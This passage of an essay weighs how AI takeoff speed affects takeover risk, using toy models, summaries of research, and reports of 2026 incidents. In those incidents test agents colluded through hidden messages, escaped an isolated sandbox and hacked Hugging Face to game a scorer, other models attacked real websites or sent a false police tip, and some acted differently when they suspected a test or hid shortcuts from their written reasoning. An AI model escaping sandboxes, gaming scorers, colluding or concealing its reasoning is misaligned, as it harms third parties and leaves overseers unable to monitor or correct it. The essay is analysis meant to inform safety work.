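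Between these extremes, speed matters if the problem can be solved but solving it takes time. If human researchers needed five years, they would finish in a ten-year takeoff but not in a three-month one. Trustworthy AI working 50 times as fast could do the same research in a little over five weeks, so people would be safe in both cases. Speed would then matter only if takeoff were shorter than that, or if the work included something AI could not speed up, such as a long experiment or an agreement between governments.

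## How much doubt reduces the importance of takeoff speed

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that takeover-capable AI will never be built has less reason to care about takeoff speed than someone who is sure it will be. How much less depends on what that person expects to happen if it is built, and on the downsides of a slower takeoff.

### A model with invented inputs

A simple model can show how these beliefs combine:

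takeover risk = m × [p(late) × exp(−r × w_late) + p(early) × exp(−r × w_early)]

Here p(early) is the chance that AI can take over at around human level, and p(late) is the chance that it can do so only at very high capability. The remaining probability is the chance that AI can never take over. The chance that AI at the threshold would take over if nobody had corrected anything is m. The warning period lasts w years, and r is the yearly rate at which people correct course. If r is constant, the chance that they have not corrected course by the end of the warning period is exp(−r × w).

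The numbers that follow are illustrative. Let m be 0.4 and r be 0.5, which gives people a 39% chance of correcting course within one year and a 95% chance within six. Let the chances of never, late and early be 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose a slow takeoff gives a warning period of six years if the threshold is high and one year if it is low, while a fast takeoff gives six months if it is high and about five weeks (0.1 years) if it is low.

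The risk of takeover is then 17% if takeoff is fast and 5.4% if it is slow. About three-quarters of this 11.5-point reduction comes from the case in which the threshold is high. In that case, a slow takeoff gives six years of warning, which cuts the contribution to the total risk from 9.3 percentage points to 0.6. If the threshold is low, even a slow takeoff gives only a year of warning, and the contribution falls from 7.6 points to 4.9.

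If a sceptic raises "never" to 90% and scales the other two chances down to 6% and 4%, the risk falls to 3.4% in a fast takeoff and 1.1% in a slow one. A slow takeoff now removes only 2.3 percentage points of risk, a fifth as much as before, but a fast takeoff is still about three times as dangerous. The ratio stays the same because the added doubt multiplies both risks by the same number. The sceptic can therefore agree that a slower takeoff is safer and still have reason to sacrifice less for it.

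### Other kinds of doubt

Doubting that AI could take over *early* makes takeoff speed more important. If the whole 50% goes to "late", a slow takeoff cuts the risk from 15.6% to 1.0%. If it all goes to "early", the risk falls only from 19.0% to 12.1%. So takeoff speed should matter roughly twice as much to someone who becomes convinced that takeover needs very high capability, provided people can keep learning throughout the longer warning period.

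Greenblatt worries that schemers may learn to hide, which is a reason to think people can't keep correcting problems throughout a slow takeoff. If only the first of the six years brings reliable warnings, and people correct nothing afterwards, the risk in a slow takeoff rises from 5.4% to 12.1% in the original version of the model.

The rate of correction also matters a great deal:

| Yearly rate of correction (r) | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Points removed by slowness |
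|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 19.3% | 13.8% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 5.4% | 11.5 |
| 2 | 11.0% | 1.1% | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1 |

Takeoff speed matters most when people need months or years to make corrections. It has no effect if they never correct anything, and little effect if they correct nearly everything within weeks.

Nobody knows the true rate r, and this uncertainty makes a slow takeoff less valuable than it would be if r were known to equal its average. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average is still 0.5, but the risk in a slow takeoff is 11.5% instead of 5.4%, while the risk in a fast one hardly changes. Six years of warning don't help if r is 0, and people would probably manage with fewer if r is 1. A slow takeoff therefore lowers the risk by only 5.8 percentage points compared with a fast one, about half as much as before. Unlike doubt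 about takeover, doubt about correction makes the risks of slow and fast takeoffs more alike.

A person's doubt about takeover may itself depend on speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor's partly does. If a slow takeoff gave defences time to improve, it might raise the probability of "never" from 50% to 70%, which would lower the risk in a slow takeoff from 5.4% to 3.3%. Another sceptic might put "never" at 90% if takeoff is slow but only 50% if it is fast. For this person, a slow takeoff cuts the risk from 17% to 1.1%, a drop of 15.9 points, compared with 11.5 points for someone who puts "never" at 50% either way. A sceptic whose confidence depends on a slow takeoff may therefore have more reason than others to want one.

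### One-time and per-year risk

The analysis so far assumes that a slower takeoff has no downside. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished step risk, the danger of passing through a transition, such as driving once over a weak bridge, from state risk, the danger of remaining in a situation, such as living below a weak dam. A step risk is taken once, whereas a state risk accumulates with each year spent in the situation.

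The model treats takeover as a one-time risk, but people also face risks every year, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might reduce. Suppose a slow takeoff delays that help by five years, and each year carries a 0.5% chance of some other catastrophe as bad as an AI takeover. The delay then adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk. With "never" at 50%, a slow takeoff removes 11.5 points of takeover risk, far more than the delay adds, but with "never" at 90% it removes only 2.3 points, slightly less than the delay adds. The two effects are equal when "never" is about 89%.

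This break-even point depends on the background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a slower takeoff is better until the probability that AI will never be able to take over reaches nearly 98%. The calculation also assumes that finishing the takeoff ends the other dangers. If AI makes it easier to design pathogens, as Smith fears, finishing sooner might increase those dangers.

Some sceptics may think "never" is even more likely than the higher figure implies. If the other inputs stayed the same, the probability of "never" in a slow takeoff would have to be about 99% to match the sceptics' median forecast of 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. But those sceptics may have had other reasons for a low estimate, such as confidence that people will correct course, and their forecast stopped at 2100.

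The essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* examines how long to wait before using a superintelligent system. Waiting makes the system safer but prolongs exposure to background risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe deployment exceeds the yearly background risk. If the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to deploy is when it reaches about 1% if the background risk is 0.1% a year, or about 9% if the background risk is 1% a year. A government that cares mainly about its own survival faces more danger each year than humanity does, so it may deploy too early from everyone else's point of view.

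The answer also depends on whose deaths count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive, and counts deaths from ageing and disease among the harms of delay. He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average, so a person's risk of dying is around 2.5% a year. Five years of delay would then give each person about a 12% chance of dying before superintelligence could help. If takeover would kill everyone, a slow takeoff in the model would stop being worth the delay once the probability that AI will never be able to take over reached about 50%, instead of 89%.

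In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is zero or a few years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting gains people little. He often prefers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which is roughly a fast approach followed by a slow final stage. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much longer delays to lower the risk of extinction.

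### Going faster to be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a more general reason to doubt that slower is safer. Suppose the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means fewer years at each dangerous level. This lowers the total risk if technology eventually becomes safe, even though the danger rises sooner. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

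They also give a reason to expect safety eventually. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they give up more consumption to stay safe. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is 0.1% when society leaps ten years ahead. Skipping those ten years of risk raises the chance of surviving forever by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

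The effect is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technology. In this part of their model, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time the same progress takes and multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, so the total risk changes by a factor of:

2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each new technology is equally dangerous however fast it comes, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Doubling the speed doubles that risk if ζ is 2 and halves it if ζ is 0. These results assume that safety policy doesn't change. When society chooses the best policy, faster progress can lower the risk even at some values of ζ above 1.

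Much of the concern about a fast takeoff amounts to saying that ζ is well above 1, because safety work takes time and faster progress leaves less of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve only as time passes, however fast other technology advances. In that case, enough acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Their main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, and their policy analysis assumes that society responds to danger in the best way. A takeoff in which AI advanced faster than the defences against it would violate the first assumption and probably the second.

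Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* says that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against making AI takeoff a few years longer, because people may need that time to respond.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The model uses one number to represent all doubt about whether AI will be able to take over. Carlsmith instead reaches his estimate of about 5% by dividing the doubt among six premises and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

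| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
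| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact figure, which ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high estimates for each premise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He also warned that a long chain of premises can make the total misleadingly low, because people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. AI might also disempower humanity in ways that do not fit all six premises.

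None of the premises is about takeoff speed, but it affects the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any failure that cost trillions, and doubted that such a failure would necessarily grow into full disempowerment, especially in a slower takeoff. A faster takeoff would leave less time to learn from failures and would turn a lead of a few months into a larger advantage in capability.

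Suppose a fast takeoff raised these two premises to 80% and 70%, and a slow one lowered them to 50% and 20%. These figures are not his. The total would be about 11% for a fast takeoff and 2% for a slow one. Even the largest possible effect on these two premises could change the total by only about 20 percentage points, because the chance that the first three are all true is only 21%. Doubt about the early premises therefore limits how much speed can matter, just as "never" does in the simple model.

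But some of this doubt is only about dates. The 35% chance that powerful AI agents are not feasible by 2070 includes cases where they arrive later, such as in 2080, and takeoff speed would matter as much then. Without the first premise, that such agents will be feasible by 2070, his original total would be about 8%.

### A tree of conditions

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how failures combine to cause an accident in, for example, a nuclear power plant. Near the top of theirs are six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe:

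- Superintelligence can arise from an AI takeoff.
- People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself that far.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

AI might never be able to take over, either because it cannot become superintelligent or because containment always works. Containment includes limits built into the AI, other AIs that keep it in check, and improvements to human abilities. These are separate reasons for doubt, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For instance, proof that today's AI can be contained would not show whether AI can become superintelligent.

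Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain. Their tree doesn't include a takeover without self-improving AI, so by its logic anyone who doubts an intelligence explosion can dismiss the danger. Smith's argument that steady progress could also produce superhuman AI shows why that would be a mistake. The tree includes whether takeoff happens but not how long it takes. To include speed, one would have to ask how it changes the chance that each safeguard fails.

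### When delay adds danger

In the simple model, a longer warning period can only reduce the risk of takeover. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has published a model in which it can also increase it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows AI from the point where it automates software engineering to the point where it surpasses top experts at nearly everything. The danger in any month is:

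danger = (danger of using current AI + danger of each advance × speed) × exp(−safety knowledge)

The first part of the risk builds up each month, so a slow takeoff adds more of it. The second part comes from training stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows. For a given advance in AI, the total of this second part is the same at any speed, unless safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Safety knowledge reduces both parts and continues to protect people from later, stronger AI.

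A short pause lowers the total risk only if:

safety knowledge gained per month × danger still ahead > danger of standing still for a month

In Gan's main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. At the start, the left side of the condition is about 0.119 and the right side about 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 the right side is larger, because the AI in use is very dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only adds exposure to danger.

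In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could reduce the risk by that much, so this result is not independent evidence that pauses work. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The useful result is the condition, because it shows what one would have to measure.

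Doubt about takeover does not change this condition. If the danger is only a fifth as large, both sides of the condition shrink to a fifth, so the larger side is still larger. As in the simple model, a sceptic and a believer who agree about safety research should agree on whether a pause would lower the risk of takeover, even if they disagree about how much the pause is worth.

Rules that cap risk per month also allow more total risk when takeoff is slower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments might require each company to stay below a 1% existential risk per month. A company exactly at that limit would run a total risk of about 17% over an 18-month takeoff and 51% over a six-year one. Such a cap makes a slow takeoff safe only if the company's actual risk is well below the cap for most of that time.

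### What the simple model leaves out

In the simple model, the rate of correction is the same in fast and slow takeoffs. But AI that speeds up its own development may also speed up safety research. If r rose from 0.5 to 6 in a fast takeoff, the risk would be about 5%, slightly lower than in the slow one. So takeoff speed matters only if correction speeds up less than AI does.

The model also assumes that correction is complete, though people might fix one fault and miss another. It has only two possible thresholds and doesn't count any harm AI does before reaching them. It also leaves out who controls the speed of takeoff, which matters because the companies building AI compete with each other.

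Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds three competing companies to the takeoff model. Each company gets the full benefit of moving ahead but bears only part of the danger it creates. They finish the takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would make it last 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule. The exact figures depend on assumptions about the race, including its speed, which is an input to the model. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so much of the benefit is lost.

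Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain number of competitors, companies race to build AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market has more or fewer competitors than that number.

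A slow takeoff may also become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to pause while their computing power continues to grow. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frontier at which development paused. After two years, it would need less than six. Unless monitoring becomes cheaper or responses faster, the agreement may break down. People who had counted on six years of warning would then have only the time until the pause ended, and the takeoff that followed would use more computing power than was available when the pause began.

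## Whether warnings come in time and lead to correction

Six years of warning would do little good if nobody noticed the warnings or acted on them. For correction to succeed, an incident must occur while people can still respond, somebody must detect it, and people must understand what it means. The developer responsible must then change course, and so must every other developer that could build the same kind of AI. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is about 33%.

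A slow takeoff allows more time for each step from warning to correction, but some steps may fail for reasons other than lack of time. By the end of 2026, enough incidents had occurred to show where the delays come from.

### Why a slow takeoff may give no warning

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that even a slow, smooth takeoff might give no warning that AIs were deceiving people, because he expected the most advanced AIs to have nearly identical aims. Companies run many copies of one model and adapt old models to make new ones. Competitors copy whatever works, sometimes including its known faults. AIs that help build their successors could also pass on their own aims.

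A deceptive AI might act before it is ready because a rival could otherwise act first or its developers could replace it. But if its rivals and successors all share its goals, none of them needs to act early. The first sign of deception might then be a takeover by all of them at once.

One critic replied that people could still get a warning in at least five ways. An AI might be too incompetent to hide anything, might try a deceptive plan and get caught, or might try a plan it expected to fail because its developers were about to replace it. A researcher might demonstrate the deception, or another AI might expose it. The critic thought that similar aims among AIs made only exposure by another AI less likely. Hubinger answered that AIs with similar aims are also less likely to get caught, because they are less likely to bungle a coordinated attempt, and less likely to try a plan they expect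 to fail, because an AI loses little if its replacement shares its aims.

The critic also doubted that models with similar designs would have similar aims, since developers train them further for different jobs. Humans are built very much alike and still often fail to cooperate.

Another participant restated Hubinger's argument without assuming that the AIs are alike. In this version, if AI masters deceiving people and judging whether a takeover would succeed before it masters taking over, its first attempt will probably succeed, even if all three abilities improved gradually. Greenblatt has a similar worry about schemers that can hide long before they can take over. The critic asked why such AIs wouldn't also deceive people about smaller matters, where researchers could catch them.

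### Danger without a sudden jump

Warnings can also come without leading to correction. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has a chapter on correction. He thinks correction could fail even without a fast takeoff, a jump in capability or a single dominant AI, though any of these would make it harder. Developers may recognise a problem but find only a fix that works in the cases they test and leaves the cause in place, and they will still have strong commercial reasons to deploy the AI.

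Suppose each new generation of AI can do three times as much damage when it fails, and developers halve the number of failures each time. After five generations, failures are 97% rarer, but the expected damage is more than seven times as high. These numbers are invented, but they show how people could steadily reduce visible incidents while the danger grows, without any sudden jump.

### How long people took to notice

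The most serious incident of 2026 involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to leave each other messages. They then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research investigated part of the incident at OpenAI's request. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

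The chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent left the first message. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded a shared service and it failed. OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing.

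The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. It said so publicly the following day, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents misbehaving.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

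This activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

Another incident went unnoticed for much longer. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic took about two months to find the tip. It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent it.

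Anthropic had been searching for incidents in the meantime, but one of its August searches covered only unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 was already public. Its cybersecurity searches would not have covered a police form either. People who search for a repeat of the last incident can easily miss a different kind of incident.

More time would help with some of this. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was producing new training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it paused all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The checks might have kept up if development had been slower.

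But OpenAI's staff already had important evidence in May and June. The main problem was that it did not reach the right people or seem serious enough. OpenAI had software that could monitor the models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A slower takeoff would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to extend the monitoring.

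A slow takeoff also doesn't slow down the AI that already exists. The agents found login credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and had extensive control of several of its computer clusters by 12 July. People will need monitors that work within minutes even if the next generation of models is years away.

### Whether similar agents acted as one

The Hugging Face incident is some evidence about Hubinger's argument, because most of the agents were copies of one model. The agents cooperated without anyone planning it. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. Agents divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training that allowed agents to cooperate.

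But the copies did not all act the same way. Some read the messages, judged the activity unethical and left. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others interfered with each other or tried to stop the transfer of private data. So copies of a model can behave differently depending on what they have read, even if training gave them the same tendencies.

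This supports the critic's view that clumsy AIs will give warnings. It is weaker evidence about AIs that are trying to stay hidden until they can take over, because these agents were trying to get a better test score and had no reason to wait.

### Understanding what went wrong

One company's disclosure can help others find incidents they have missed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A later, much larger search found the four incidents Anthropic knew of by then and nothing else as severe. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August.

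Working out why the models had behaved this way took longer, and OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August, five weeks after it traced the attack. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. During training, models had also received rewards after getting around the limits of their environment. OpenAI now gives models credit for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

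Anthropic tested a similar explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave nearly as badly. This is good evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating can cause much more dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic does not think such rewards were the only cause of the real incidents.

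Extra time probably helps most with experiments like this. Researchers need weeks to propose a cause, train a model in which it is present, and see what happens. In a very fast takeoff, the model they were studying could be obsolete before they finished.

People can also disagree about whether an incident counts as a warning. In the 2020 exchange, one participant thought a warning shot would have to kill someone or cost millions of dollars, because people who had ignored milder evidence would keep ignoring it. Hubinger's critic thought evidence that convinced experts would be enough, even if it came from a laboratory. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", although it involved no attempt to take over anything beyond computer systems. Developers changed their practices even though nobody had died, which supports the critic's view.

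### Signs that become less reliable

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* suggests that warnings can get harder to interpret as AI develops. For the paper, published in October 2026, twelve weeks after AISI stopped the runs, AISI replayed the situation with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

The lower attack rate may therefore exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the runs it believes are real and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, it will attack in 24% of all runs. A newer model that suspects a test in 60% of runs will attack in only 12% of all runs, even if it still attacks in 30% of those it believes are real.

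Anthropic's models may have been more willing to attack real systems in the July incidents because their testers had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. Some of the models seem to have kept believing this after seeing evidence against it. But AISI found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The model could apparently recognise the harm, since it often said that such an attack would be harmful when researchers asked it separately.

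The other finding concerns the reasoning that models write while they work, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in this reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement.

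Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Fortune notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that even without such accidents, this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the risk that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

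Extra time could make this problem worse if developers use it to train away only the visible signs of bad behaviour, as in Greenblatt's scenario. Extra time helps if they use it to find the cause of that behaviour, or to develop tests that still work when a model suspects it is being tested.

### What one developer can do

Developers acted quickly once they recognised a problem. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day its investigation started. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

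These measures took substantial computing power, time and staff. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring.

In July, OpenAI had described an earlier case in which correction seems to have worked. During limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from what they had seen, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. These steps were easier because only a few people had been using the model.

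The changes in August did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has since resumed this training without live internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

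On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers the false police tip and other actions on real websites, including some run by the US government. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

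A single developer can therefore stop within hours and keep some work paused for weeks, even at considerable cost. This does not require a slow takeoff. But most of these measures contain or monitor AI, and they do not show that developers have corrected its tendencies. On the day OpenAI shelved its model, two months after a widely publicised warning, AISI reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

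### Getting everyone to act

One developer's pause is much less useful if others continue. The table compares several responses by how many days they came after OpenAI's public admission on 21 July. Some of the later ones also responded to other incidents or to AI in general.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports incidents of its own | 30 July | 9 |
| OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | 18 August | 28 |
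| Alabama's attorney general demands information from OpenAI | Week of 24 August | About 35 |
| Members of the US Congress introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI | September | 42–71 |
| Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | 9 November | 111 |
| Reuters reports that the EU plans formal investigations | 4 December | 136 |

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though getting them to agree might be difficult. Anthropic had already called for a lawful way for companies to coordinate the pace of development and verify what the others were doing.

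The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a small step towards common rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

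The EU has more power to compel companies, because its AI Act already allows it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to its market and impose fines. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the EU planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which these incidents happened. If they are right, the EU would have to change the law before it could use these powers in response to the incidents.

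In the United States, federal review of new models is voluntary, and the government had not published its details when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) appeared in August. That month, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the development of advanced AI, but it has not become law.

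Governments therefore need extra time much more than companies do. The earlier example of a government response allowed 11 weeks for an investigation and 26 for an order. After more than 19 weeks, the EU was still preparing to open its investigations. A response this slow would come too late in a takeoff that lasted only a few months, even if everyone involved wanted it to succeed.

More time is not enough if governments lack the legal power or the will to act. Suppose extra years raised the chance of success at each of the first four steps of correction from 80% to 95%, but the chance of the fifth, that all developers would change course, stayed at 20%. The chance of completing all five steps would rise only from 8% to 16%. If people also used those years to reach an enforceable agreement, and this raised the chance of the last step to 60%, the total would be 49%.

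A developer with a large lead could still gain time for everyone by stopping alone, though how much time depends on how soon others can build something similar. In July, AISI reported that leading open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Hugging Face disclosure was four and a half months old when Reuters reported the EU's plans. If the gap was still the same by then, open models might soon be able to do what OpenAI's agents did in July, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

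### If someone steals the model

A leak or theft could remove even that delay. In his interview with Patel, Christiano worries that a company might build very powerful AI, decide to hold it back for safety reasons, and then have the model or the methods for building it leaked or stolen. China, for example, might steal it in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The company would then lose the option of slowing down, even if it saw that its models were becoming dangerous.

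Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals when it finds signs of scheming in its model. If the model is secure, the company can stop for several months and still be ahead. But if a rival has a copy, the company would lose its lead by stopping, and the rival could immediately continue the dangerous work from the same point. The company might therefore keep going even though it had detected the problem and understood it correctly.

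This is why Christiano wants developers to put security ahead of better algorithms. He also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice problems and respond properly.

The Hugging Face incident gives another reason to improve security, because the AI itself might leak what a company is trying to protect. OpenAI's agents broke into some of its internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, according to Axios. OpenAI has since tightened access to model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model.

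A slow takeoff gives developers more time to secure their models, but also gives thieves more time to steal them. If the chance of theft were 10% a year, the total chance would be under 3% over a three-month takeoff and 65% over a ten-year one. A stolen model would also stay close to the state of the art for longer if progress were slow.

Extra time helps only if developers use it to make theft much less likely. The security work Anthropic began in April had met most of its goals by early summer, so a few months can bring real improvement. Keeping out a determined state would probably take much longer, so developers would have to begin well before their models were worth a state's full effort to steal.

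## Whether defences and rivals keep pace in a slow takeoff

The takeover threshold depends on the defences and rivals an AI would face. An AI that could break into every bank and power company today might fail if those companies had first spent five years repairing their software with AI's help. A slow takeoff would give them that time. If defences improve at least as fast as AI does, AI may never be able to take over, however capable it becomes. So the chance that AI will never be able to take over depends partly on takeoff speed.

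In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) applied the same scale to countries at war and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. One critic replied that Germany's army would soon have broken down in 1910, because it relied on trade and supplies that the earlier world could not provide.

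Suppose AI starts 400 points below the world's defences and gains 200 points a year. If the defences never improve, AI catches up in two years. If they gain 50 points a year, it takes two years and eight months, and if they gain 200, AI never catches up. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, AI catches up in about 11 weeks when the defences still gain 50 points a year, but never catches up when their gains also rise tenfold, from 200 to 2,000. A slow takeoff therefore helps most with defences that AI cannot speed up, such as new laws or the replacement of old equipment.

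### Why nobody might get far ahead

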